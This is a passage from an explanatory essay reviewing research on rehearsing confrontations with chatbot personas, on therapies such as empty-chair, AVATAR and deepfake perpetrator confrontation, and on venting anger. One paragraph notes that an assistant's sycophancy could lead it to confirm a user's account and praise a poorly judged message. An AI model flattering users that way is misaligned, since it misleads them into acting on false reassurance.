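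Each of the 86 participants named two difficult conversations and practised the easier one with a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to be hard to convince. Half of them also received a suggested skill before each message, then a rating of the message and a chance to rewrite it.

Practice alone raised confidence by 17% and reduced fear by 25%, but improved skill by only 0.1%. Practice with feedback raised confidence by 44%, reduced fear by 41% and improved skill by 17.6%. The better skills carried over to the harder conversation, which participants hadn't practised, but the gains in confidence and the drop in fear mostly did not. A student who rehearses asking for an extension may therefore be just as afraid of raising the remark in March.

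The skill result is less certain than it appears. Lin and colleagues scored skill with the same model that gave the feedback, so some participants may have learned to write what scores well with that model. Its ratings also matched clinicians' ratings only moderately well (0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). Everyone used the chatbot and received a worksheet from the therapy manual, so the trial can't show how much confidence the worksheet alone would have given them.

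### Feeling more confident

More recent trials also find that people feel readier after practice, but often feel just as ready after something simpler. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (Duddu, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 267 people who had worked under a supervisor. All prepared to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used a system called Trucey, which asked about the supervisor's personality, gave advice in small steps and then played a supervisor with a matching profile, designed to be mean and resistant. Others used ordinary ChatGPT or read a handbook with the same negotiation advice.

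On a five-point scale, fear fell by 0.19 with Trucey and by 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. Duddu and colleagues report the difference between Trucey and ChatGPT as significant, though its t-value of 1.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Trucey and the handbook hardly differed in their effect on fear. People's sense of empowerment rose by 0.26 with the handbook and by 0.04 with each chatbot. Willingness to start the negotiation rose by similar amounts in all three groups.

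In interviews with 15 other people, participants valued the chance to practise but found the AI's advice fragmented. One compared the handbook to a printed map. *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), the team's later reflections, explains that people wanted an overview before specific guidance, but Trucey began with specific, turn-by-turn advice. This is a reason to read or make notes before opening the chat.

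A trial with 87 psychology students and trainee therapists had a similar result. In *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes*, practice with chatbot patients made participants feel more competent and less insecure, but no more than watching recorded role-plays did.

In *ConvoDojo* (Cross, Santos and colleagues, 2026), 145 managers practised difficult conversations with simulated employees. Their confidence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Before practising, nearly 60% said they would do extra paperwork to avoid such a conversation. Afterwards, the managers were willing to do about five minutes less of it on average. The study had no comparison group that didn't practise, so thinking about the subject for half an hour might have had some of the same effect. Managers who considered themselves effective found such conversations easier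 but didn't score any better in them.

People who perform better can even feel less confident. After their argument with the researcher, the people who had trained with Rehearsal rated themselves as more forceful and less yielding than the comparison group did, although they had made fewer threats. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the training made people better at noticing when they were being forceful. If so, a student who feels less confident after practice may have learned more than one who feels ready.

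### Doing better in the next conversation

Practice without feedback can make people worse. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise on simulated patients with or without AI feedback. Those with feedback asked better questions and were better at reflecting back what the patient had said. Those without it became about half a standard deviation less empathetic. But practice alone helped build confidence, according to Stanford HAI's *Using LLMs to Improve Workplace Social Skills*.

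Louie and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The simulated patients objected to unwanted suggestions, so the counsellors made fewer of them. But the patients reacted in much the same way to empathetic and unempathetic replies, so the counsellors who received no feedback gradually stopped trying to be empathetic. People learn whatever the simulation rewards, so if a persona of a boss backs down whenever the user gets angry, the user practises getting angry.

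The largest trial also found that practice alone did little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people each had three short conversations with chatbots playing someone in trouble, for example after losing a job. Only 2.9% of those who just practised improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 21.6% of those who received feedback from an AI coach between conversations. A language model did the scoring, and comforting someone is a different skill from standing up to them. But both trials suggest that a user shouldn't expect to improve just by repeating the conversation.

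Cross and colleagues found the same pattern in a setting closer to a workplace dispute. Managers in the study first spoke to a simulated employee who kept arriving late, then to one who was hostile to a colleague. Their scores rose between the two conversations. Managers who had received both instructions and feedback in the first session scored higher in the second than those who had only practised. Many complained that the simulated employees were too agreeable, and one called them "more reasonable and thoughtful than those I sometimes deal with".

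A study with human judges provides stronger evidence. In *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had 51 clinicians and trainees spend 30 minutes either reading or practicing with a simulated cancer patient and receiving feedback. Before and after, each participant spoke by video to an actor playing a patient. The actor and four other raters scored the conversation without knowing which training the participant had received. Practice improved the overall score by 0.09 more than reading did, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is modest, but it shows that skills learned with a chatbot can carry over to a live conversation with a person. However, the actors played cancer patients, who had no reason to defend their own conduct, as someone who hurt the user might.

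The obvious source of feedback for a user with a homemade persona is the assistant itself. Lin and colleagues compared suggestions from GPT-4, without their added methods, with those of clinicians, and raters found the two similar only 6% of the time, versus 83% for IMBUE. Current models may do much better than GPT-4 did, but they still have only the user's account. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, could lead an assistant to confirm that account and praise a message that would go badly in the adviser's office.

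### With the real person

None of these trials recorded what happened when participants had the conversation they had been preparing for. Shaikh and colleagues tested people immediately after training and say they can't tell whether the effect lasts. Few studies have even moved from the laboratory to a classroom, according to *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), which used Louie and colleagues' system in a graduate psychotherapy course.

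Tools for couples come closest to real disputes. *ConflictLens* (Chun, Zhang and Xia, 2025) lets users upload a real conflict with a partner, mark their own negative behaviour and practise other replies, but only three experts evaluated it. In *SpeakSoftly* (2026), people used an app during real conflicts over four weeks and filled in a questionnaire the same day. That app helps during an argument rather than before one, but the same method would suit studies of rehearsal. Researchers could ask users a month later whether they had spoken to the person, what the person said and whether they regretted the conversation.

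People are already practising on replicas of their bosses without such evidence. Zhang reports that users in China gave an AI chat logs and notes from meetings with their bosses, had it analyse how the bosses communicated and worked, and used the result to simulate work situations. Zhou Tianyi, the engineer who created Colleague.skill, cautioned against using the tool to copy people. Zhang doesn't say whether anyone handled the real boss better afterwards.

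Such records could help users practise a request that the boss has dealt with before, such as a request for leave, but would be less useful for a first complaint about the boss's own behaviour. Lin and colleagues were more cautious than either these users or Trucey. On clinicians' advice, they asked only what the other person had done and not what their personality was like, even though this might have made the chatbot more realistic.

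### A rehearsal with Professor Holt

In another invented exchange, the student from the earlier example wants Professor Holt to stop criticizing her in front of the group. She uses the full description, in which Holt writes short sentences and apologizes only if the student proves that Holt got a fact wrong.

The student begins, "You humiliated me in March, and you owe me an apology." The persona replies, "The chapter was not ready." When she asks the assistant to step out of the role and comment, it points out that she opened with an accusation and asked for an apology, which Holt rarely gives. On her second attempt she writes, "In March you told the group that my chapter was a waste of your time. Next time, please send me your criticism in writing before we meet." The persona answers, "Fine. Send the draft by Monday."

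This rehearsal is useful even if the persona predicted Holt wrongly. She now has a factual opening and a request that Holt could grant without admitting fault, and she has kept going after one cold reply.

The rehearsal becomes misleading if she takes "Fine" as a prediction of Holt's reply. Leaving out the line about apologies would have been worse, because the persona might then have answered her first message with "You're right, and I'm sorry. The department was putting me under pressure that week." She would have had no reason to try again, and would go to the meeting with her worst opening, expecting remorse and believing an explanation the model had made up. If the real Holt asked only when the next draft was coming, she would have no reply ready.

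She can reduce this risk by running the conversation several times with different instructions, so that Holt refuses in one version and changes the subject in another. She can then judge the practice by whether she has something to say each time.

### When the other person is violent

In the conversations discussed so far, the likely bad outcomes are a refusal, a damaged relationship or, with a boss or adviser, retaliation at work. Confronting a violent partner or parent can lead to an assault, however well the user has chosen the words. Less fear and more willingness to start the conversation, which are counted as successes in these trials, could then do harm. They are good for someone who wants a raise, but someone who is right to be afraid may need that fear to stay safe.

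A persona is also a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to confront the real person. It can produce threats, but it has no information about whether that person has been drinking, has a weapon or will wait until the children are asleep. If its replies become gentler as the chat goes on, the user may repeatedly practise a confrontation that ends calmly and come to expect the same at home.

Shaikh and colleagues' theory assumes that both sides can resolve the conflict in good faith, but they acknowledge that some conflicts are too dangerous for this and may require extra support or disengagement. Their system, Rehearsal, couldn't handle such cases, and they recommend that future systems identify them and warn the user that practice may not work.

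Lin and colleagues gave participants the numbers of two crisis lines in case the chat upset them. This is a sensible precaution for the session, but it doesn't address whether the real conversation would be safe. ConflictLens includes an exercise in which users mark their own negative behaviour. This makes sense for two people who argue badly, but it could harm someone whose partner hits them, because they might conclude that better phrasing would have prevented the violence.

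A practice tool should ask about threats, past assaults and fear of the person before it offers any roleplay. A warning inside the tool would help only if the user mentioned the violence, and someone who has got used to violence may describe the partner as "difficult". Anyone who would answer yes to any of the screening questions should speak to a domestic violence advocate before rehearsing, first about whether to have the conversation at all, then about where they could go if it turned violent.

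## Confronting a simulated offender in therapy

Someone whose abuser is dangerous, dead or out of reach can still confront a stand-in. Ottingerová, Halamová and Szitás (2026), in *Experiential therapies including Chairwork*, trace the idea to the early 20th century and to Jacob Moreno, the founder of psychodrama, a therapy in which patients act out scenes from their lives. Researchers have since tested several versions of it. These therapies are the closest tested parallel to a chatbot persona of someone who hurt the user, but the evidence is indirect because no chatbot played the offender in any of the trials. Either the patient imagined the offender's replies or a therapist spoke them.

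### The empty chair

In empty-chair work, the patient sits opposite an empty chair and imagines someone in it. Therapists use the method for "unfinished business", meaning lingering hurt or resentment towards an important person in the patient's life. The therapist helps the patient describe the hurt to the imagined person, express the anger or sadness they held back at the time, and say what they needed and never got. The patient can also change seats and answer as the other person. If it goes well, the patient either comes to understand the other person, and perhaps forgives them, or holds them responsible for the harm.

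A patient who moves to her father's chair and speaks as him has to work out what he would say. She knows that the words are hers, and she may find that she expects contempt or regret from him. A chatbot persona generates his replies for her.

*Resolving "unfinished business"* (Paivio and Greenberg, 1995) reports the best-known trial, which compared 12 weeks of therapy using the empty chair with a class about unfinished business. The 34 clients included people with old injuries from parents and partners. Those who used the chair improved more on every measure and largely kept their gains a year later. However, they probably had about ten hours of therapy, while the class lasted six, so the trial can't show how much the chair itself contributed.

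In *Resolving Unfinished Business*, Greenberg and Malcolm (2002) studied 26 clients and linked better outcomes to telling the imagined person about an unmet need during the dialogue and to coming to see that person differently. Clients who did these things may already have been recovering, but the finding suggests that a user who only insults a persona leaves out much of the exercise.

The empty chair's advantage seems smaller when it is compared with other active treatments. A University of Ottawa thesis, *The differential effects of the empty chair dialogue and cognitive restructuring*, compared it with questioning the beliefs behind lingering anger and found no advantage for the chair. Ottingerová and colleagues describe a trial with 32 young adults who were still angry with a parent. Therapy using the chair and family sessions with the real parent both reduced their anger, but only the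 family sessions made them less inclined to avoid closeness. The review rated only two of its 22 trials as having a low risk of bias.

Confronting an abuser in the chair can also be hard to bear. In a trial of 45 adults abused as children, some spoke to the abuser in the chair while the others explored the same memories with the therapist. Both groups improved similarly, but 20% of the chair group dropped out, compared with 7% of the others, a difference of only a few people. In interviews for *Chairwork in schema therapy for patients with borderline personality disorder*, 19 of 29 patients said chair work had been difficult to start, and 13 said a short explanation beforehand had helped.

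### Imagery rescripting and revenge

Imagery rescripting also takes place in the patient's imagination, but the patient goes back into a memory and changes what happens. *Sleep's role in updating aversive autobiographical memories* describes the first steps of a session for healthy volunteers with memories of bullying, rejection or false accusations. After five minutes of breathing exercises, the volunteer closes their eyes and describes the memory in detail, including sounds and smells. They then retell it from the beginning up to the worst moment.

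At that point the patient imagines something that didn't happen. For example, their adult self might walk into the room, stop the offender and comfort the child. The patient then imagines the scene again with its new ending. Twardawski and Syuleyman note in *Imagery rescripting of interpersonal transgressions* that this technique is now among the most effective treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and that Dutch guidelines recommend it. Researchers suspect that it works partly by giving patients a sense of control over the situation.

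Patients often want the new ending to include revenge. *Revenge fantasies can be satisfying but are they also dangerous?* (Jarrett, 2013) describes an experiment in which Laura Seebauer and colleagues showed several dozen healthy students three five-minute film clips of torture and abuse. After each clip, the students imagined attacking the perpetrator, stepping in without violence, or taking the victim to a safe place such as a beach. Imagining the safe place reduced anger most and left the students happiest and most relaxed. Imagining revenge didn't produce more rage than imagining non-violent intervention. When the students saw pictures of the perpetrators the next day, their reactions didn't depend on what they had imagined.

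That reassuring result came from students who had watched strangers suffer, and the researchers asked about feelings rather than behaviour. In *The effect of aggressive fantasizing on aggressive inclinations*, Twardawski, Angerl and Lobbestael (2024) studied 245 people who had been treated very unfairly in the previous two years and were still upset about it. Guided by an audio recording of about seven and a half minutes, participants imagined returning to the worst moment and confronting the wrongdoer. One group imagined shouting, insults and threats. The other imagined calmly describing what had happened, how it felt and what they had needed, then making a request, such as for an apology.

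Afterwards, the participants rated how likely they were to shout at, threaten or hurt the person in future. On a scale from 1 to 6, the aggressive group averaged 2.12 and the calm group 1.62. Both averages are low, but the difference of 0.69 standard deviations (Cohen's d) is fairly large for a single short exercise. The difference was larger among people who usually take their anger out on others.

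Twardawski and Syuleyman later asked 271 people to imagine that someone they knew had mocked their failed cake at a party, and then to imagine either taking revenge on that person or forgiving them. Those who imagined forgiveness felt less bad, were more satisfied that justice had been done and had weaker aggressive intentions. The two groups felt equally powerful. Twardawski and Syuleyman suggest that revenge fantasies may affect people's intentions more than their feelings, which would explain why Seebauer's team found no harm.

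Neither of these experiments included a group that imagined nothing, so they can't show whether imagining revenge made people more aggressive or imagining the peaceful version made them less so. They also measured intentions, not behaviour. But they are closer than therapy to using a persona in one respect, because participants were alone with a recording and had no therapist to notice them getting angrier. A user who wants to confront a persona would do better to copy the calm script than the aggressive one.

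Another worry is that changing a memory in imagination could make it less accurate. *When does imagery rescripting become a double edged sword* tested this with 267 healthy people who had watched a distressing film. Those whose instructions emphasized sensory detail remembered the film more accurately. But the participants made up their own images, whereas a persona supplies the offender's words.

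### AVATAR therapy

In AVATAR therapy, people with psychosis who hear hostile voices talk to a simulated figure that answers them. Julian Leff invented the therapy in 2008, according to *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis* (Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues, 2018).

The patient spends about 20 minutes using a computer to create a face and voice for the figure. A match of roughly 70% is good enough. In later sessions, the therapist sits in another room and talks to the patient both as a therapist and, through voice-changing software, as the avatar. The avatar begins by repeating the abuse the patient hears, and the therapist encourages the patient to stand up to it. *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, the protocol for the largest trial, describes a second phase in which the avatar gives way and the conversation turns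 to the patient's own concerns, such as beliefs about the voice.

The confrontation is a small part of each session and lasts about ten minutes. Before it, the patient and therapist go over the past week, choose a theme and, if necessary, practise. Afterwards, they discuss how it went, and the patient takes home a recording.

*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of that trial, AVATAR2, which randomly assigned 345 people to six sessions, twelve sessions or usual care alone. The twelve-session version also explored how past abuse, bullying or discrimination might have shaped the voice. At 16 weeks, distress on a scale from 0 to 20 was 1.05 points lower with six sessions than with usual care alone, and 1.60 points lower with twelve. At 28 weeks, the differences had shrunk to 0.62 and 1.06 points and were no longer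 statistically significant.

People in the longer therapy did still hear voices less often at 28 weeks. *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life*, which used phone questionnaires from 200 of the participants, found that they were also less distressed from moment to moment. But neither version improved trauma symptoms. Because the therapy was compared with usual care, it is also unclear how much of the benefit came from regular contact with a therapist, although in Craig and colleagues' earlier trial the therapy did better than supportive counselling at 12 weeks.

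Of those offered the short version, 82% completed it, compared with 58% for the long one. Garety and colleagues think the direct work on trauma may explain some of the difference. They recorded 58 serious adverse events, mostly psychiatric admissions and other crises, with 14 in usual care, 14 in the short therapy and 30 in the long one. Those 30 included two deaths, one a suicide. An independent committee judged that the therapy caused none of the 58 events, but it couldn't rule out a link for six. Therapists saw the long-therapy patients more often, so they had more chances to hear about problems. Even so, the higher count is a reason for caution with people who are already very unwell.

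The avatar in AVATAR therapy represents a voice the patient hears, which may or may not resemble a real abuser. The therapy therefore offers better evidence about answering a hostile figure than about confronting a particular person.

### The offender's face on a screen

Deepfake therapy gives the simulated offender a real person's face. *Initial development of perpetrator confrontation using deepfake technology* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2022) describes the first two cases, both women who had lived through repeated sexual violence when they were young. An intensive eight-day treatment had ended their PTSD, but six months later they still blamed themselves, and one had relapsed.

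Each woman supplied a photo of the offender, which software turned into a moving face on a Zoom call. A psychologist in another room spoke in his own voice, and the face's lips moved with it. To play the offender, he had a set of standard replies and instructions to be empathetic and to relieve the woman's self-blame. A second psychologist was there to support her. She had prepared for weeks with a list of questions and could stop at any time.

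Jill (a pseudonym) confronted a former boss who had assaulted her when she was 15. She trembled at first and couldn't look at him. By the end of the 90-minute session, she had told him that he was weak and that she would never forgive him. She later went back to the shop where it happened and was no longer afraid. Meg confronted the leader of a group of older boys. His answers made her angrier and angrier, and she finished by telling him to drop dead and slamming the laptop shut.

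Both women improved, as this table shows. Questionnaires measured their self-blame and PTSD symptoms a week before and after the session, and their sense of power over the offender immediately before and after it.

| Measure | Jill, before and after | Meg, before and after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-blame | 4.5 to 2.0 | 3.2 to 1.2 | People with PTSD typically score 3.2 |
| PTSD symptoms (0 to 80) | 11 to 4 | 47 to 16 | Above 33 suggests PTSD |
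| Power relative to the offender (11 to 110) | 59 to 95 | 52 to 94 | A group without clinical problems averaged about 65 |

These are large changes for one session, but two cases without a comparison group can't show that the deepfake caused them or that they lasted. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that developed the technology, but the original article declared no conflict of interest. *Corrigendum* (van Minnen, ter Heide and colleagues, 2023) corrected that declaration.

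Meg asked whether the boy had chosen her deliberately, and the psychologist playing him answered that "it could have been any child". Afterwards Meg said she had realized that she was just a random victim. This seems to have relieved her, but the psychologist had no way of knowing whether it was true. Chatbot personas have the same problem. Because the simulated offender always responds with empathy, van Minnen and colleagues recommend guidance after the session, especially for patients who plan to confront the real offender.

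A later trial has different rules for the figure's replies, which should be truthful as well as helpful, according to *To evaluate the acceptability and effectiveness of a deepfake victim-perpetrator confrontation*, its entry in the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen. If the real offender would probably not apologize, the figure doesn't either. The trial is for ten people aged 18 to 27 who have had at least eight sessions of trauma treatment. They rate their worst symptoms every day for a randomly chosen 10, 15 or 20 days before the confrontation and for ten days after it. If each person improves only after their own confrontation, it is a more likely cause than the passage of time.

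ter Heide, Bicanic and colleagues, in *Deepfake perpetrator conversation for adults with sexual abuse-related posttraumatic stress disorder*, published the full plan in 2026, without results. The confrontation now takes half a day, including preparation and a debriefing, and involves two therapists.

### Planned exposure and mere repetition

ter Heide and colleagues base their method partly on emotional processing theory, which also underlies exposure therapy. In this theory, a traumatic memory ties the offender to danger and helplessness. Treatment has to bring up the fear and then provide an experience that doesn't fit those associations. Simply bringing up the fear again and again may achieve nothing.

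Therapists therefore work up to the hardest situation in steps. Jill had faced her memories and a photo of her boss in earlier treatment before she spoke to his moving face, and she went to the shop only after that. A chatbot user can easily skip the earlier steps by asking the chatbot to play the abuser at their worst on the first evening.

The patient also stays with the fear long enough to find out that they can bear it, or that what they dreaded doesn't happen. The fear doesn't have to disappear. A user who panics after two messages and closes the app may learn from the relief that leaving kept them safe. But staying longer isn't enough by itself, because an hour of insults from a persona could confirm a user's sense of being powerless, a danger covered in a later section. In AVATAR therapy, by contrast, the patient practises answering back and the avatar gradually loses power.

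Afterwards, the patient and therapist discuss what the experience meant. A patient who cried throughout may think the session failed until the therapist points out that she said everything she had come to say. Without the therapist, she might go on thinking it had failed.

Even planned exposure is demanding. Ottingerová and colleagues describe a trial with 95 PTSD patients. Some received prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly recount the trauma and approach things they have been avoiding, and a third of this group dropped out. The other group used chairs to put their own beliefs on trial, and 13.6% dropped out. PTSD symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups, so more intense exposure isn't necessarily better.

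### What a user alone lacks

A persona can copy the conversation with the offender, which is the most visible part of these therapies. The table lists what the therapist adds and whether a user alone with a chatbot has it.

| What the therapist supplies | How the therapies provide it | Does a user alone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | AVATAR2 excluded people in an acute crisis. The later deepfake trial excludes anyone who can't fully grasp that a therapist is speaking. | No. Someone in crisis can start at any time. |
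| Pacing | The therapist prepares the patient, keeps the dialogue short and watches how they react. | Partly. The user can pause or soften the persona, but has to judge this while upset. |
| Control of the figure's replies | A therapist speaks every line and can change course at once. | Partly. The description steers the persona, but it may give in too soon or become crueller than intended. |
| An end | The session has a time limit and finishes with a discussion. | No, unless the user sets a limit and keeps to it. The persona is still there at 3 a.m. |
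| Follow-up | The therapist asks about the following week and can respond if the patient gets worse. | No, unless the user tells someone. |

A user can fill some of these gaps by setting a timer, writing down beforehand what they want to say, and arranging to call a friend afterwards. Judging their own fitness for the exercise is much harder, and the people who most need someone else's judgement may be the least likely to ask for it. Jill and Meg had both completed intensive treatment, and two psychologists were involved in each session, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen to an untreated person who tried the same conversation alone.

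AI may eventually take over the therapist's part in the dialogue. Garety and colleagues wrote in 2024 that work would soon begin on conversational agents that could speak as the avatar, partly so that patients could practise between sessions. A patient with a therapist could do something similar with a chatbot persona if the two agreed on its description in advance and the patient brought the transcript to the next appointment. The therapist could decide whether the exercise was suitable and discuss it afterwards, but the model would still generate the offender's words with no therapist present.

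## Venting anger at the chatbot

A user who only wants to vent isn't preparing for a meeting and doesn't need a particular answer from the persona. Most of the evidence on whether venting helps is indirect and comes from experiments with punching bags, a voodoo doll and chatbots that listened to complaints. The direct evidence consists of a few remarks by users, and it is often unclear whether the chatbot they attacked represented a real person.

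Several of these remarks come from the teenagers whom Blake and colleagues studied on Character.AI's Discord server. One wrote that "angst bots help me get out my anger", and another made bots for venting and angst. An angst bot is a dark or troubled character, such as a manipulative childhood best friend or a soldier with PTSD. Blake and colleagues distinguish these characters from the Proxy, which reflects someone the user knows, so an angst bot may be unrelated to the person who caused the anger. Other teenagers used angst bots because they were bored or wanted to cry before school.

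Some teenagers attack the chatbot characters. One insults them, and another repeatedly struck a character with lightning. A character called Alice the Bully had more than 316 million chats, and one 15-year-old discovered her through a YouTube video about putting her in her place. Blake and colleagues compare much of this to tormenting characters in the game The Sims, though they don't claim that all of it is harmless. A teenager bullied by classmates could also use Alice as a ready-made stand-in for them.

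Adults have argued about the same behaviour. *Men are creating AI girlfriends, verbally abusing them, and bragging about it* (Taylor, 2022) describes users of Replika, an AI companion app. One man alternated between insulting his chatbot girlfriend, pretending to hit her and begging for forgiveness. Another Reddit user thought it far better to let out aggression on a chatbot than on a person, because nobody gets hurt. But the same user feared that practising abuse in private could lead to abuse of real people. The general view on Reddit was that users shouldn't berate the chatbots. Taylor doesn't say whether any of these chatbots represented someone who had hurt the user.

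### Does expressing anger reduce it?

The defence of abusing a chatbot depends partly on the catharsis hypothesis. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Bushman (2002) traces the modern version to Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud, who wrote in the 1890s that an injured person finds release in an adequate reaction, such as revenge. Later writers compared anger to pressure that builds up in a closed container until the person lets some out or explodes.

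A rival theory, from the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz, predicts the opposite. It holds that memory links angry thoughts, feelings and urges, so activating one tends to activate the rest. Someone who shouts insults at a pillow therefore keeps them all active and practises being aggressive.

Bushman tested the two predictions on 600 students. Each wrote a paragraph about abortion and got it back with terrible marks and a note calling it one of the worst essays the reader had ever seen. They were told the note came from another student, who didn't exist. Bushman then randomly assigned the students to three groups of 200. One group hit a heavy punching bag for as long as they liked while thinking about the critic, with a photo of the supposed critic on a screen. The second group hit the bag while thinking about getting fit, and the third sat quietly for two minutes.

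The students also rated their mood and played a reaction-time game against the supposed critic. Before each round, they chose how loud a blast of noise the critic would hear after losing, and they controlled how long it lasted. Bushman combined loudness and length into one aggression score that averaged about zero across all the students.

| Group | Anger (15 to 75) | Aggression | Positive mood (10 to 50) |
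|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thinking about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 | 30.1 |
| Hit the bag, thinking about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 | 29.7 |
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | -0.21 | 29.6 |

The students who thought about the critic were angrier and more aggressive than those who sat quietly, by about 0.3 standard deviations on each measure. That is a small effect, and even these students described themselves as only "a little" angry on average. But if catharsis worked, they should have been the calmest. They weren't in a significantly better mood either.

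What students thought about while punching seems to have mattered more than how often they punched. Those who thought about fitness hit the bag more often than those who thought about the critic (128 times versus 112), yet they were less angry. The fitness group didn't differ significantly from the quiet group in anger or aggression. The experiment had no group that thought about the critic without hitting anything, so it can't show whether punching made those thoughts worse.

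This counts against venting at a persona, because a user can't shout at a chatbot version of an ex-partner without thinking about the ex-partner. Bushman quotes an advertisement for Wham-It, a toy for hitting that has a clear pocket for a photo or drawing. A persona serves the same purpose as the photo but holds the user's attention much better.

Dwelling on an injustice can also keep anger going. Bushman describes an experiment in which students read about a professor who treated a student unfairly and imagined being that student. Those who then spent 20 minutes writing about their thoughts and feelings were angrier than those who wrote about neutral subjects, such as the layout of the local post office. A student who spends the evening venting at a chatbot playing Professor Holt is probably closer to the first group.

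In a 1977 review, Russell Geen and Michael Quanty concluded that expressing anger can calm the body, but only if people direct it at the person who provoked them and don't expect that person to retaliate. Venting at a substitute didn't have this effect. A persona can't retaliate in real life, but it is still a substitute. A very convincing one might have some of the same effect as the real person, but that is a guess. Geen and Quanty also concluded that venting doesn't reduce aggression and may increase it.

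### What 154 studies found

*A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. It separated activities that decrease physiological arousal, such as breathing exercises and meditation, from those that increase it, such as running or hitting a bag. It measured effects with Hedges's g, the difference between groups in standard deviations, where a negative value means less anger, hostility or aggression.

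Calming activities had a fairly large average effect of -0.63. Activities that stir up the body had an average effect of -0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.13 to 0.09. The average effect was -0.03 for specifically aggressive activities, such as kickboxing or smashing things in a rage room. It was -0.13 for punching or kicking an object, but this was based on only seven results and was not statistically significant.

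On average, then, these activities neither reduced anger nor made it worse. In coverage of the review by ScienceAlert, a science news site, Bushman said that any good feeling people get from venting reinforces aggression. The average doesn't show that, though his own experiment found some harm when people thought about their critic.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Activities that increase physical arousal raised anger and aggression in students (0.33) but reduced them slightly in everyone else (-0.18). Results also tended to be worse in laboratories than in everyday settings. Since Bushman studied students in a laboratory, his experiment may make venting look worse than it would be for a 40-year-old at home. But the everyday activities included ball games and exercise classes, which have little in common with shouting at a former boss.

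The review is also an imperfect guide to chatbots because the individual activities for which it gives results are all physical, while typing an insult takes almost no effort. Typing one may still get a user worked up, but nobody in these comparisons was arguing with a character that replied.

The evidence for even calming activities is weaker when people are already angry. The effect was -0.68 for unprovoked participants and -0.22 for those whom researchers had provoked, and the second figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Breathing exercises are still a better choice than hitting a punching bag, but a user who has just read a cruel email probably won't get the full headline effect.

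### Getting even with a voodoo doll

Liang, Brown and colleagues (2018) report a more encouraging result in *Righting a wrong*. They tested whether employees abused by a supervisor feel less unjustly treated after taking symbolic revenge on a picture of that supervisor. They argue that people retaliate partly because it restores their sense of justice, so harmless retaliation might do the same.

Improbable Research's *Retaliation on a voodoo doll (symbolizing an abusive supervisor) restores justice* (2018) reports that the first experiment paid 195 full-time employees in the United States and Canada $1 each. The Cord's *Laurier professor researches the role of voodoo dolls in the workplace* describes the three groups. One group recalled an incident of abuse, labelled an online voodoo doll as their supervisor and had a minute to attack it with pins, pliers or fire. Another group also recalled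 an incident but labelled the doll "nobody" and only traced its outline. The third group was a baseline.

Participants then filled in missing letters in words. Someone preoccupied with injustice is expected to form more words about injustice. In an invented example, "unf" followed by three blanks could become "unfair" or "unfold". Employees who had attacked the doll showed less sense of injustice than those who had only traced it.

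A second experiment with business students had a similar result. ScienceAlert puts the number of students at 206, while SHRM, an organisation for human resources staff, gives 150. In the notes to their published data, Liang and colleagues report that 42 participants asked the researchers not to use their answers, which may explain part of the gap. They also report that 30 participants told to harm the drawn doll didn't do so.

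Asking people outright whether they feel better might lead them to give the answer they think the researchers want, and the word test avoids this. Mental Floss reported that people who had attacked the doll felt less angry, but the data notes list no measure of anger or later behaviour for either experiment. The comparison group had just recalled being abused and then traced a doll, so the study can't show that revenge works better than a walk or a talk with a friend.

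Bennett Tepper, a management scholar who writes about abusive bosses, made a similar objection in *Bully Bosses and the Coping Power of Voodoo* (2018). He accepts that the voodoo doll may bring immediate relief but sees no evidence that it works better in the long run than forgiving the boss or learning from the experience. That seems right, and it applies even more to a persona, because a user can attack it every night for months.

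Liang has said that other symbolic acts, such as throwing darts at a picture of the boss, might work too, according to ScienceAlert. Insulting a chatbot version of the boss seems to be a similar act. But unlike a doll, a chatbot can argue back, and if it denies everything, the user may end up feeling more unjustly treated than before.

### Why these findings don't conflict

Bushman's and Liang's findings seem to conflict because they measured different things. Someone can enjoy an outburst and feel that things are fairer, yet still be angry enough to hurt the other person.

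| Outcome | How researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Bushman asked students how much they enjoyed hitting the bag, and about their mood. | Average enjoyment was near the middle of a 10-point scale. Mood was no better than after sitting quietly. |
| Anger | Bushman's students rated words such as "furious". | Higher after hitting the bag while thinking about the critic. |
| Aggression | Bushman recorded the noise that students chose for the critic. | Higher after hitting the bag while thinking about the critic. |
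| Felt justice | Liang and colleagues counted words about injustice. | Fewer such words after harming the doll. |

In other research, on mindfulness, Liang measured aggression by the number of pins people stuck into a doll of their supervisor, as Kawawada explains in *Horrible boss?* Sticking pins in the doll can therefore be an act of aggression and still leave the person feeling that justice has been done.

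The situations also differed. Bushman's students were reacting to a new insult from a stranger, while Liang's employees were recalling an old one from someone with power over them. Employees usually can't answer back without risking a promotion or their job, so a minute in which the boss is helpless may mean more to them than hitting a bag means to a student with a bad mark. This could also explain why the idea of a persona appeals to people who had to stay silent at the time.

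Suppose the student from the earlier examples spends an hour calling the Holt persona a bully and a bad supervisor. She may log off pleased to have had the last word for once. But she has also spent that hour thinking about the remark in March, and may be more likely to send the real Holt a sharp email that evening. She would miss that risk if she judged the session only by how good it felt.

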